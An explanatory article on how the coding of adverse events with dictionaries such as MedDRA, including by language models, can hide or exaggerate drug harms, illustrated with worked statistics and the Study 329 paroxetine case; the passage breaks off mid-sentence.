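# How the coding and classification of adverse events can hide drug harms

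## How a patient's complaint becomes a number in a safety table

A company testing a drug in people has to record adverse events, which are any unwanted medical occurrences in trial participants, whether or not the drug caused them. A headache is an adverse event, and so is a leg broken while skiing. Nobody can tell from a single headache whether the drug caused it, so trials compare how often headaches occur with and without the drug. If 12% of the people on the drug had headaches and only 5% of those on a placebo did, the drug probably causes headaches.

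Doctors at dozens of trial sites describe the same complaint in different ways, so someone has to decide which descriptions mean the same thing before the complaints can be counted. Drug safety specialists call this step coding. A coder matches the doctor's words to an entry in a coding dictionary, a fixed list of medical terms, which groups its entries into broader categories such as heart problems or psychiatric problems. The coder usually works for the sponsor, the organization that pays for and runs the trial. For most new drugs, the sponsor is the company that hopes to sell them.

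Most coding and classification is routine and accurate. But a harm that a patient reports and a doctor records can still fail to show up in the published table because of the term or category someone chose for it. The same choices can also make a harm look bigger than it is.

### One event, from the clinic to the journal

In an invented example, a patient in a trial of a new painkiller mentions at a scheduled visit that her stomach has been turning over since Tuesday and that she can't face breakfast. The doctor who sees her, called the investigator, decides whether to record this and what to call it, then enters "queasy" on the case report form, the standard record that the trial site fills in for each participant. "Queasy" is now the verbatim term, meaning the investigator's own words for the event before any coding. The name is slightly misleading, since the patient's own words are lost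 unless they survive in the clinic's notes. The investigator also records on the form when the event began and ended, how severe it was, whether it was serious and whether the drug might have caused it.

Almost nobody can check the investigator's first decision, whether to write a complaint down. The sponsor's monitors compare the forms with the clinic's notes, so they can catch an event missing from the form only if it is in the notes.

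The form then goes to the sponsor, and a coder on its staff or at a contractor matches "queasy" to a term in the dictionary. Software often makes the obvious matches and leaves the rest to a person. If the wording is too vague to code, the coder can send a query back to the site. The event is assigned a preferred term, here "Nausea", which is the standard dictionary term under which the sponsor will count it. In a double-blind trial the coder shouldn't know which treatment the patient got, which makes it hard to deliberately favor the drug when coding individual cases. But blinding doesn't protect against a coding rule that is wrong for every patient. A rule that puts a dangerous event under a mild-sounding term hides it in both groups, and if the drug causes the event, more cases are hidden in the drug group.

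The sponsor's statisticians then count the people who had each event. They normally ignore repeat episodes, so someone who felt sick on nine separate days adds one to the row for Nausea. The heading above that row, for all gastrointestinal disorders, also counts each person once. A participant with both nausea and diarrhea adds one to each of those rows but only one to the heading, so the total for a category is usually smaller than the sum of its rows.

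These tables go into the clinical study report, the long technical account of the trial that the sponsor writes for regulators. A regulator who has the patient-level data can compare each verbatim term with its preferred term and look for bad matches. The journal article usually carries a shorter table, often with only the common preferred terms. Its readers can't check for bad matches because the table doesn't include the investigators' words.

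Anyone who wants to add up one harm across many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry where sponsors post summary results, has to redo part of the coding first. *CTG-DB* (2026), a project to make the registry's safety tables comparable across trials, tried to match their event descriptions to MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which regulators and companies now use. Of about 138,000 distinct descriptions, 18% matched a MedDRA term exactly, and a looser match on overlapping fragments of text brought the total to 59%. The rest aren't necessarily errors, and these percentages count each description once, however many patients it applies to.

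### Why code at all

Swapping a doctor's words for a standard term loses information. Leaving the words alone can lose the harm. Suppose 200 people take a drug and 200 take a placebo, and the investigators write down four phrases:

| Verbatim term | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 6 | 2 |
| Felt nauseous | 5 | 2 |
| Queasy | 4 | 1 |
| Feeling sick | 3 | 1 |
| All four, under "Nausea" | 18 | 6 |

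Chance could easily explain any one of the first four rows. The last row compares 9% with 3%, and a gap that wide, in either direction, would occur by chance in only about one trial in fifty.

The FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends that sponsors make sure each investigator's verbatim terms get a standard preferred term. According to its guidance, quoted in *The What and Why of MedDRA* (Qureshi, 2016), consistent and accurate coding "maximizes the likelihood that safety signals will be detected", a signal being an early sign that a drug may be doing harm. The agency also suggests using one dictionary for all the trials of a drug. The guidance therefore leaves sponsors responsible for the consistency and accuracy that this benefit depends on.

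A regulator can do the coding instead of the company selling the drug. Australia's regulator, the TGA, assigns MedDRA terms to reports about medicines already on the market before the reports enter its public database.

### The five levels of MedDRA

Oracle's help page *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* is the source for how the dictionary classifies "queasy." The counts come from Qureshi's slides and are for version 19.0, from 2016.

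| Level | Example | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | 27 |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | 335 |
| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | 1,732 |
| Preferred term | Nausea | 21,920 |
| Lowest level term | Queasy | 75,818 |

The coder chooses only the lowest level term. Each of these belongs to exactly one preferred term, and the levels above follow automatically. The official introductory guide, MedDRA (2024), defines a preferred term as a descriptor for a "single medical concept", which may be a symptom, a diagnosis or a procedure. The lowest level terms under it include synonyms, spelling variants and narrower versions of the same concept. For example, "Bruising of face" and "Bruising of leg" both lead to the preferred term Contusion. The system organ class is the broadest level. Most of the 27 classes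 cover a part of the body, as cardiac disorders does, but one covers infections anywhere in the body and another covers surgical and medical procedures.

A small difference in the lowest level term can change where a case is counted. Neutropenia is a shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. In Qureshi's slides, "chronic neutropenia" is coded to the preferred term Neutropenia, while "neutropenic fever" is coded to Febrile neutropenia, which gets its own row in a safety table. Both preferred terms fall under the high level term Neutropenias, but published tables seldom show that level.

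The dictionary also deliberately omits terms for severity, except where severity is part of the diagnosis, so the same term, Vomiting, covers a patient who vomited once and a patient who vomited until she needed a drip. The investigator rates severity in a separate box on the form, and readers have to look for that rating in a separate table, if the paper includes one.

A preferred term can belong to more than one class. Influenza, for example, is listed under both infections and respiratory disorders (Garmann, Samdal and colleagues, 2025, *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA*). To avoid counting one case of flu twice, MedDRA's maintainers give every preferred term a primary class, and a standard summary table shows it only there. The primary class is usually the one for the part of the body where the illness shows itself. Infections, tumors, and inherited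 or congenital conditions are exceptions. Each has its own class because, the maintainers say, a signal is easier to spot when such events are grouped.

That is a good reason, but it means that someone who reads only the respiratory rows won't see the flu. The effect is stronger for the class called Investigations, which holds test results, because its terms belong to no other class. A raised liver enzyme goes there, while hepatitis goes under hepatobiliary disorders. A reader who checks only the hepatobiliary rows will miss every patient whose liver damage showed up only in a blood test, even if every event was coded correctly.

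### How much room the coder has

"Queasy" is easy to code. To test harder descriptions, Garmann and colleagues gave 26 Norwegian drug safety officers 11 real ones from the national registry of suspected drug reactions. Only 36% of the answers matched the terms the researchers had chosen with help from a MedDRA trainer. The officers substituted a different term in 30% of the answers, left something out in 18%, and added an unnecessary term in 6%.

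One description came from a patient on a migraine drug who felt down, moody, unusually tired, worn out and short of energy. The standard answer has five preferred terms: depressed mood, somnolence, fatigue, asthenia (weakness) and mood swings. A sensible coder might choose only two of these, or a different five. The researchers dropped a twelfth description from the scoring because they couldn't agree on the right answer themselves. That patient had headaches, dizziness, purple lumps on the chest and a spot that looked like skin cancer.

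The 36% figure comes from hard cases, because the researchers chose ambiguous descriptions and the officers handle reports about marketed drugs, which are often in the patient's own words. Coders do better on ordinary descriptions. Garmann and colleagues cite a study of HIV trials in which a committee reviewed the work of two trained coders and found 12% of it inaccurate, with more errors on the descriptions the coders had rated as difficult. They also cite a 2018 comparison in which FDA experts checked more than 3,000 codes chosen by patient representatives against the regulators' own and found that fewer than 3% differed. Coding seems to be reliable for plain complaints, such as an upset stomach, but much less reliable for unclear ones, such as a teenager's ambiguous act of self-harm.

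Automated coding also involves choices. *AskGLP1* (Xue, Somani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to code the side effects that people on weight-loss drugs described on Reddit and WebMD. Human checkers, choosing from the same ten candidate terms as the model, agreed with it on 96 of 100 side effects, but two runs of the model on identical material disagreed on 3.2% of the codes. The system also gives a single code to a phrase that names several complaints, so it would have recorded fewer than five terms for the migraine patient.

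### Who keeps the dictionary, and how big it is

MedDRA belongs to the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical rules. A separate body, the Maintenance and Support Services Organization, does the daily work under an ICH committee. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, who all work there, describe the routine in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*. New versions come out on 1 March and 1 September. Any user, including a drug company, can ask for a new term or a change to an old one, and the organization's medical officers and an international panel decide. Regulators and academics use the dictionary for free, and companies pay according to their turnover. In response to COVID-19, the organization issued a special release with 68 new terms in April 2020.

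Every release comes with a document describing the changes since the previous one. MedDRA (2022), for example, covers the changes from version 25.0 to 25.1. Xue and colleagues worked from an index of 82,124 lowest level terms in version 29.1, the current version in late 2026. The full total is probably higher, because the dictionary also keeps retired terms so that old data stay readable, and coders don't need those for new text. Version 11.1 had 67,195 lowest level terms.

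The coding dictionary changes twice a year, so the same words can lead to different preferred terms in different versions, which makes trials a little awkward to compare. Analysts deal with this by converting everything to one version, and that mostly works. Xue and colleagues took more than a million event entries from the FDA's database of side effect reports, coded in versions 16.0 to 29.0, and converted all but four.

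### Before MedDRA

MedDRA first became publicly available in March 1999, so many trials that people still argue about used older dictionaries. Before then, companies had no common dictionary. American companies mostly used the FDA's own list, COSTART (Coding Symbols for a Thesaurus of Adverse Reaction Terms), together with a general classification of diseases. European companies used a World Health Organization list, and Japan had its own versions of both. Companies with enough money adapted these lists or built their own. SmithKline Beecham, which made the antidepressant paroxetine, derived a dictionary called ADECS from COSTART. In one trial in adolescents, the company counted suicidal events under the term "emotional lability".

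MedDRA's maintainers criticize the older lists for having too few specific terms for data entry and too few levels for searching. They also warn that a term carried over from an older list may have a different preferred term in MedDRA. Recoding a 1990s trial in MedDRA can therefore change its safety table even though nothing about the patients has changed.

### Where the disputes arise

Arguments about hidden harms concern four kinds of decision. Coders choose a term for each event, and choices that are defensible for each patient can still spread one harm over several rows of the table. Analysts decide whether to report preferred terms, whole classes, or a special search that collects related terms from across the dictionary. Investigators and sponsors label events with terms such as "serious" or "related to treatment", which affect where an event appears and how much attention it gets.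 In some trials, a committee decides whether an event meets the trial's definition, for example whether an episode of chest pain was a heart attack.

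## How splitting and miscoding shrink a real difference

Accurate coding can still hide a harm. If coders file one kind of complaint under several correct terms, each term gets a small count, and a difference in those counts between treatment groups looks like chance. Drug safety specialists call this splitting, or signal dilution.

### Agitation under five names

Suppose a trial gives a drug to 200 patients and a placebo to another 200, and 24 people (12%) on the drug become agitated, compared with 10 (5%) on the placebo. To judge whether chance could explain such a difference, statisticians calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02 here. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.05 statistically significant, so this difference would count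 as significant.

Suppose the investigators described the agitation in different ways, and the coders matched each description faithfully but gave each patient only one term.

| Preferred term | Drug | Placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agitation | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Restlessness | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Nervousness | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Feeling jittery | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Irritability | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Any of the five | 24 | 10 | 0.02 |

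The patients are the same and every code is defensible, but none of the five rows has a p-value near 0.05. Splitting the events between just two terms would also have made the difference statistically non-significant, since 12 against 5 gives a p-value of about 0.14. A larger trial could make up for the split, but it would need about 1,330 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a single term at 2.4% against 1%, compared with about 245 for the combined events at 12% against 5%.

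Correcting for the number of terms makes a split difference even harder to detect. A safety table can have dozens of rows, and testing them all is likely to produce some "significant" differences by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 for the five agitation rows alone. With 2 cases on placebo, a row needs 10 cases on the drug for a p-value below 0.05 and 13 for one below 0.01, and these rows have 4 or 5. Splitting therefore reduces the count in each row and, by adding rows, makes the threshold stricter for the whole table.

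The combined row would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction either. In a table of 72 terms, the correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0007, and the combined row's p-value is 0.02. Bonferroni reduces false alarms but makes real harms easier to miss, which is usually the wrong trade-off in a safety table. An analyst who had chosen agitation in advance as the only harm to test would need no correction and would detect it.

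### What a 5% cut-off leaves out

Most readers of a journal article see a table of side effects rather than a p-value. The table has a cut-off, and often lists only the terms that affected at least 5% of patients in some group. Similarly, ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't require sponsors to list non-serious events unless they affected more than 5% of a group.

In a group of 200 patients, a 5% reporting cut-off is 10 patients. If 24 patients on the drug have agitation and all are coded under one term, agitation passes the cut-off. If they are split evenly between two terms, both terms still pass, with 12 patients each. With three terms of 8 patients each, none passes, and with five terms the largest has only 2.5% of patients. In both cases the published table omits agitation, although about one in eight patients on the drug had it.

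Cut-offs keep tables manageable, since the full list for a large trial can run to hundreds of rows, many with a single case. But sponsors apply them after coding, usually to preferred terms, so a complaint that can be coded under several terms is more likely to fall below the cut-off and be left out.

A reader who does get the full list, perhaps from an appendix, may notice that all five rows differ in the same direction. Adding them up can still overcount patients, because a patient who was both restless and irritable appears in two rows.

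### How many names real complaints have

Five terms for agitation is a modest assumption. The FDA's Office of New Drugs keeps lists of the preferred terms that its reviewers can count together as one medical concept. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025), a test of software that tries to rebuild those lists, reports 128 preferred terms for anxiety, 69 for depression, 27 for insomnia, 17 for self-harm, 9 for irritability and 1 for palpitations. The lists include some loosely related terms as well as near-synonyms, so 128 is not a count of the ways to say "anxious". Grouping terms in this way is the main remedy for splitting.

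Terms for the same problem can also fall into different classes, as they do for liver damage. Coders can record low blood sugar as "Hypoglycaemia", a disorder, or as "Blood glucose decreased", a test result.

Splitting also occurs in real trials. *Knowledge-based Graphical Method for Safety Signal Detection in Clinical Trials* (Vandenhende, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) used software that groups terms by similarity of meaning to analyze the public results of a twelve-week trial of JZP-110, a stimulant for the sleep disorder narcolepsy. The trial reported only 18 distinct preferred terms, and the software put 12 of them into a single cluster that it labeled a stress response. The cluster included anxiety, nervousness, insomnia and increased heart rate, and its incidence rose with the dose.

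In a gene therapy trial in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, the software also grouped 44 of 72 terms into 7 clusters. One cluster contained "Hepatic enzyme increased", "Elevated liver function tests", "Liver injury" and several other terms. Every term in it was more common with the gene therapy than with placebo.

These are demonstrations more than tests. Vandenhende and colleagues work for the company that makes the software, and doctors already expected the effects it found. They had no patient-level records, so they averaged the ratios for the separate terms and couldn't say how many patients had at least one of them. Whether insomnia and a fast heartbeat are one harm is a medical judgment that can't be made from similar wording. Still, 12 of 18 terms is a lot of splitting for one small trial.

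### What fine terms are good for

A shorter dictionary would reduce splitting, but it would hide other harms through lumping, which means counting a grave harm together with common mild complaints. Suppose 6 of 200 people on a drug and none of 200 on placebo have a grave event, which gives a p-value of 0.03. If a broad row combines those 6 with a mild complaint that 40 people in each group had, the row shows 46 against 40, the p-value rises above 0.5, and the difference draws no attention. A broad, mild-sounding term can cause lumping, such as the "emotional lability" that SmithKline Beecham used for suicidal events in adolescents.

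Broad terms also leave out facts that doctors need. Garmann and colleagues gave Norwegian drug safety officers descriptions to code, including one of a patient whose blood pressure fell seriously after the start of anesthesia for gallbladder surgery. The standard answer was "Procedural hypotension", but 10 of the 26 officers chose "Hypotension". That term is accurate, but someone searching the registry later would see only low blood pressure after a drug and would not know that the patient was in an operating room.

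The strongest argument for fine terms, I think it is fair to say, is that the loss runs in one direction.

A fine-grained dictionary does little damage by itself, because an analyst who has the fine terms can always add them up. Once cases are grouped under a broad term, nobody can separate them without going back to the investigators' words. Fine terms become a problem when a sponsor reports their separate counts as if they didn't need to be combined.

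### The arithmetic of wrong labels

Some labels are simply wrong, and the damage depends on which way they are wrong. Sensitivity is the share of people with the harm who get the right label. Specificity is the share of people without the harm who correctly don't get it. Together they determine the risk that appears in the table:

observed risk = sensitivity × true risk + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true risk)

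The first part of the sum is the true cases that the label catches, and the second part is the false ones. Suppose the true risk is 6% on the drug and 2% on placebo, a ratio of 3, and that the label catches 60% of true cases. If specificity is perfect, the observed risks are 3.6% and 1.2%, and the ratio is still 3. If specificity is 0.98, the sums are:

- drug: 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.02 × 0.94 = 0.0548
- placebo: 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0316

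The ratio falls to about 1.7. In a trial with 500 patients in each group, the expected counts look like this:

| Labeling | Drug | Placebo | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 30 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.002 |
| Sensitivity 0.6, specificity 1 | 18 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.98 | 27 | 16 | 1.7 | 0.12 |

An error rate of 2% has such a large effect because it applies to nearly everybody. In the placebo group, 490 of the 500 people don't have the harm, and about 10 of them (2%) get the label anyway. The label catches only 6 of the 10 true cases, so most of the placebo count is false. For a rare harm, a few false cases can distort the ratio more than missing 40% of the true ones.

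The observed gap in percentage points follows a different rule. Subtracting one group's formula from the other's shows that it equals (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × the true gap. The true gap of 4 points shrinks to 2.4 with perfect specificity and to 2.3 with a specificity of 0.98. The false cases therefore barely change the gap, but they add noise, which raises the p-value from 0.02 to 0.12.

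The same formula applies to splitting. Each of the five agitation rows includes about a fifth of the agitated patients and no one else, so its sensitivity is about 0.2 and its specificity is 1. The ratio in each row stays close to the true 2.4, but the counts are too small for it to be reliable.

This assumes that errors are equally common in both groups. Equal errors pull the ratio toward 1 on average, although chance can move it the other way in a single trial. Unequal errors can move it in either direction. With true risks still at 6% and 2% and specificity at 1 (no false positives), if the label is applied to 90% of cases on the drug but only 45% on placebo, the table shows 5.4% against 0.9%, and the ratio doubles from 3 to 6. If it is applied to 40% of cases on the drug and all of them on placebo, the table shows 2.4% against 2%, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Unequal errors can also make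 a harmless drug look dangerous. If the true risk is 2% in both groups, labeling 90% of cases on the drug and 60% on placebo produces a ratio of 1.5.

Coding errors can become unequal between treatment groups when coders know which treatment a patient received. Some of the officers Garmann and colleagues interviewed let the suspected drug guide their coding. For a brain hemorrhage after a fall, some would have coded a head injury if the patient took a drug that acts on the brain, but not if the patient took a blood thinner. Others objected that the drug should make no difference. Blinding the coders in a trial should prevent this, unless a side effect reveals the treatment.

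Even when coders are blinded, a single coding rule will affect the groups unequally if the drug's cases look different from the placebo group's. Suppose a drug mostly causes inner restlessness, while agitated patients on placebo mostly describe worry. A rule that codes restlessness under a term other than agitation will then remove more agitation cases from the drug group's count, even though the coders apply it the same way to everyone.

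### How often coders disagree

Few researchers have measured coding errors. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, searched the literature systematically and found only one study that compared coders with each other. Its two coders chose different preferred terms for 12% of the adverse events, and experts rated 8% of the coding as medically inaccurate. Garmann and colleagues cite what is probably the same study, of HIV trials, but give 12% as the rate of inaccuracy.

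Errors on that scale wouldn't hide the agitation in the first example. If a row missed 12% of the true cases and included no false ones, 24 against 10 would become about 21 against 9, with a p-value of about 0.04. Random slips by trained coders are therefore a smaller worry than a consistent policy of splitting, or one bad rule. But the error rate is an average, and as Schroll and colleagues point out, it matters which symptoms the coders disagree about. They also note that nobody had studied whether coders agree more as the dictionary grows, because exact matches become more common, or less, because a vague complaint could fit more terms.

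Later figures range from excellent to poor, partly because the studies measured different things. In the FDA comparison, *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information* (2018), fewer than 3% of the codes differed, but the reviewer only had to approve or reject codes that others had already assigned, which is much easier than choosing the same ones independently. The researchers also left out 95 entries that the reviewer couldn't assess. One was "hose hurts my ears", from a patient on oxygen, which had been coded as "Skin irritation". Counting all 95 as errors would roughly double the error rate, to about 6%.

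The Norwegian officers had to choose terms themselves. They often missed the standard answer, but most of their substitutes were close to it. Of 152 substituted terms, 66% shared a high level term with the standard answer, and another 24% shared only the system organ class. The remaining 16 terms, or 10.5%, were in a different class, so even a total for the whole class would miss them. For one patient's swollen hands, the officers used six preferred terms between them. Five described swelling or fluid, and the sixth was "Angioedema", which can be a dangerous allergic reaction and belongs to another class.

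Some of these mismatches weren't really mistakes. For a description of worsening "low metabolism", 20 of the 26 officers chose "Hypothyroidism", and none gave the full standard answer, which included "Hypometabolism". Norwegian doctors and patients use the phrase to mean an underactive thyroid, so the officers' choice probably matched the patient's meaning better than the standard answer did. The officers' ratings of difficulty also didn't reliably predict their errors, so a sponsor that double-checks only the cases its coders find hard will miss some errors.

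### Coding by language model

Language models now do some of this coding, and their accuracy scores depend on the test as much as human coders' scores do. *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (2024) tested a system built on the small model GPT-4o-mini, which coded patients' medical histories from trials in rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. The system chose the right system organ class for 96% to 98% of entries, but the right high level term for only 87% to 90%. Preferred terms are more specific than high level terms, which leaves more room for error.

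Christof, Zeidi and colleagues (2025), in *MedLinkDE*, tested automated coding to preferred terms on 200 phrases from reports to the German regulator for vaccines and biological medicines. They left out every phrase that matched a dictionary term exactly. For each phrase, their system shortlisted 100 terms, and a language model picked one using condensed coding guidelines. It was right about 75% of the time, against 11% for simple text matching. Most of the errors were near-synonyms of the right term. Others added detail that the reporter hadn't given or got the intensity wrong, and an error of intensity could turn a grave event into a mild one.

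Patients' own language was harder to code. In *Overview of the 2025 ALTA Shared Task*, Mollá, Dai and colleagues (2025) had eight teams code phrases from an online drug forum, chosen to be unlike anything in the training data or the dictionary. The best system's first choice was right 40% of the time, and the right answer was among its top five 78% of the time. The same teams had done far better on older, public data, and one team's score fell from 80% on that data to 18% on the new phrases. Mollá and colleagues suspect that the teams had tuned their systems too closely to familiar terms, and that some language models had been trained on the public data. The test had only 85 phrases, so the exact ranking means little, but the drop suggests that any company that checks its coding software on old examples may overestimate its accuracy.

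The models have improved since then. GPT-6 Luna scored 96 out of 100 on side effects in the work of Xue and colleagues, but the test was easier because it didn't count an error when the right answer was missing from the model's shortlist. The system also coded people's reasons for taking the drugs. Agreement on those was 89%, and it fell to 81% when missing answers counted as errors.

Software can also make one mistake everywhere at once. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* offers a small example.

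A 2026 paper describes a pipeline in which a language model extracts side effects from official product documents and a program matches them to MedDRA terms. When a preferred term belongs to several classes, the program assigns the class from whichever link it loaded last, which may not be the primary one. The paper warns that a high matching rate shows only that phrases were matched to some term in the dictionary, and that near matches can blur the meaning in ways accuracy figures don't capture.

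A model can also check codes that a manufacturer has already assigned. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 recode 1,841 reports of problems with AI-enabled medical devices without seeing the manufacturers' codes. The reports use the FDA's device codes instead of MedDRA and concern devices already on the market, so the task only resembles coding in a drug trial. Four people then judged a sample of the disagreements. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's code 88% of the time for the type of event (death, injury or malfunction) and 74% of the time for the device problem. The judges agreed only about 80% of the time, so some of those choices were close.

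The choice of code changed how common different device problems appeared to be. Incorrect readings ranked first in both the makers' codes and the model's, but the second most common problem was "poor quality image" in the makers' codes and "defective component" in the model's. The difference arose mainly because the maker of one ultrasound system with faulty probes had coded the poor image instead of the broken part.

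Some of the makers' errors worked against them. The model and the makers disagreed about the type of event in 119 reports, six of which involved a death. In five of the six, the maker had coded a death and the model chose something milder, and the judges unanimously agreed with the model on three. In the sixth, a 78-year-old stroke patient who couldn't understand speech vomited and stopped breathing during an MRI scan, and the camera's position kept the staff from seeing her distress. She died, but the maker coded the event as an injury, and all four judges said it should have been coded as a death.

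## Study 329: suicidal events coded as "emotional lability"

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on depressed teenagers in a trial called Study 329. The company's coders filed most of the suicidal events under "emotional lability", a term doctors normally use for quick, exaggerated mood changes, such as bursting into tears over something trivial. The company later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which eventually released the study report, the listings of each patient's adverse events and, under restrictions, the case report forms. Outsiders can therefore compare the doctors' words with the coders' terms, which readers of most trials can't do.

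### The trial and the 2001 article

Twelve psychiatric centers, ten in the United States and two in Canada, enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 between April 1994 and March 1997. All had had major depression for at least eight weeks. The company randomly assigned 93 to paroxetine, 95 to high doses of imipramine, an older antidepressant, and 87 to a placebo. The main phase was double-blind and lasted eight weeks. Patients who improved could then stay on their treatment for another six months.

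The entry rules excluded teenagers who had a definite plan for suicide, had attempted it during their current depression, or had ever attempted it by overdose. The trial's patients were therefore probably at lower risk than many depressed teenagers. At least one patient was enrolled despite the rules, after being rated "extremely" suicidal at screening. That patient received the placebo, so any effect on the comparison would have made paroxetine look safer.

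At each weekly visit the doctor asked an open question, such as whether the patient felt different in any way, and wrote down any adverse events. The protocol, the plan written before the trial, said that the company would compare these events by preferred term and body system. It didn't name a coding dictionary, and the company used its own, called ADECS.

Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and 21 co-authors published the results in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*. They concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for depressed adolescents. *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015), a post on the blog Retraction Watch, reports that an FDA officer reviewed the trial in 2002 and judged it a failed trial, because neither drug had beaten placebo by a statistically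 significant margin. It also reports that, according to New York's attorney general, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents that year, after a marketing campaign that praised the trial's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) supported the FDA officer's view of the drug's benefit. It reanalyzed the trial using the outcome measures named in the protocol. Scores on the main depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, and chance could easily explain those differences (p = 0.20). The company had designed the trial to detect a difference of 4 points. The four measures on which the 2001 article reported a significant benefit weren't in the protocol. With so little evidence of benefit, even a modest risk of suicidal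 behavior would be a strong argument against the drug.

### What the coders filed under the term

GSK's *Appendix VII* shows the coding case by case. It contains short narratives of 11 patients who showed suicidal behavior in trials of paroxetine for conditions other than depression, including obsessive-compulsive disorder, panic disorder and social phobia. All but one were adults. Each narrative gives the investigator's verbatim term and the company's preferred term, and here are six of them:

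| Patient | Treatment | Verbatim term | Preferred term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 51 | Paroxetine | Suicide attempt | Emotional lability |
| Man, 35 | Placebo | Suicide attempt | Emotional lability |
| Man, 23 | Paroxetine | Suicide | Emotional lability |
| Man, 34 | Placebo | Overdose (intentional) | Emotional lability |
| Woman, 20 | Paroxetine | Suicidal thoughts | Emotional lability |
| Girl, 16 | Paroxetine | Intentional overdose | Suicide attempt |

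Ten of the 11 patients have "Emotional lability" as a preferred term. The term covers a suicidal thought, a suicide attempt and a death, which can't be told apart in the coded data. The exception is the 16-year-old, whose case dates from 2001. The coders evidently had a plainer term available by then, at least for her case.

In most of these cases, the doctor described the event plainly and the coding obscured it. But a doctor's verbatim term can also understate an event, and even accurate coding would preserve the understatement. The 20-year-old whose doctor wrote "suicidal thoughts" had left her parents a long suicide note and disappeared, and the police found her later that day. Another doctor used a Latin phrase meaning roughly "pretended suicide attempt" for a man whose narrative describes an intentional overdose and admission to a mental hospital.

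Of the ten patients coded to "Emotional lability", six were on paroxetine and four were on placebo. Nothing in these cases suggests that the coders chose the term to protect the drug in a particular patient. The term came from the company's own dictionary, and using it removed the word "suicide" from both columns of the safety table. An FDA reviewer later noticed this coding in the company's data on children, which helped lead the agency to have such events relabelled in 2004.

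### How the reanalysis recoded the events

Le Noury and six colleagues worked under an initiative called RIAT (Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials). Its founders ask sponsors to correct trials they have misreported, and invite outsiders to do it if the sponsors won't. They wrote to GSK in June 2013, but GSK didn't offer to correct any of its trials.

An appendix to the company's study report lists the adverse events of all 275 patients, with the verbatim term and the ADECS term for each. A research assistant copied both sets of terms into spreadsheets without the drug names. Le Noury, a research psychologist trained in MedDRA, and her colleague David Healy then worked through the verbatim terms, with one coding and the other checking. They added the drug names only after the coding was finished, so they were blind to the treatment while coding, although they could apparently see the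 company's terms.

Most of the recoding was easy, because nearly every verbatim term matched a MedDRA term directly. Events that the company had filed under "Emotional lability" became suicidal ideation, self-harm or attempted suicide, and events under "Hostility" became aggression. The company had also coded "sore throat" as "Pharyngitis", a throat inflammation classed as a respiratory problem. Le Noury and colleagues point out that a sore throat can be a sign of muscle spasm in people taking antidepressants like paroxetine, and that spasm belongs in the nervous system class. This is a fair warning against coding a cause when the doctor recorded only a symptom, but they counted almost as many respiratory events on placebo (39) as on paroxetine (42), so there is little sign that the coding mattered here.

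The table shows how many patients each source counted as having suicidal or self-injurious behavior. The last column gives the result of Fisher's exact test comparing paroxetine with placebo.

| Source | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 (5.4%) | 3 (3.2%) | 1 (1.1%) | 0.21 |
| Company's study report | 7 (7.5%) | 3 (3.2%) | 1 (1.1%) | 0.07 |
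| 2015 reanalysis | 11 (11.8%) | 4 (4.2%) | 2 (2.3%) | 0.02 |

The count on paroxetine more than doubles from the first row to the last, but in both rows the risk is about five times the risk on placebo. Even by the 2001 article's figures, five patients on paroxetine became suicidal, compared with one on placebo. A doctor who read that might have hesitated to prescribe the drug, but the article mostly called these events emotional lability.

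Part of the rise from 7 to 11 came from covering a longer period, not from coding. The reanalysis included the one to two weeks in which patients tapered off the drug, and up to 30 days of follow-up for those who had stopped because of an adverse event. One patient attempted suicide three days after stopping paroxetine. The company had counted that patient as a dropout from the six-month continuation phase, so the event fell outside the eight-week analysis.

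Le Noury and colleagues ran no significance tests on harms, because the protocol hadn't called for any and they knew of no valid way to interpret them. Keller's group, and GSK in later letters, discounted the unfavorable differences because they weren't statistically significant. That is weak reassurance from a trial this small. If the true risks were those in the study report, 7.5% on paroxetine and 1.1% on placebo, a trial would need about 160 patients per group for an 80% chance of a significant result, and this one had about 90. The difference in the reanalysis is narrowly significant at the 0.05 level. If two of the 11 paroxetine patients were not counted, the p-value would rise to about 0.06.

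The reanalysts also looked for events that had never reached the coders. They read the case report forms of 93 patients, a number that happens to equal the size of the paroxetine group but includes patients from all three groups. On these forms they found 50 adverse events that were missing from the company's listings:

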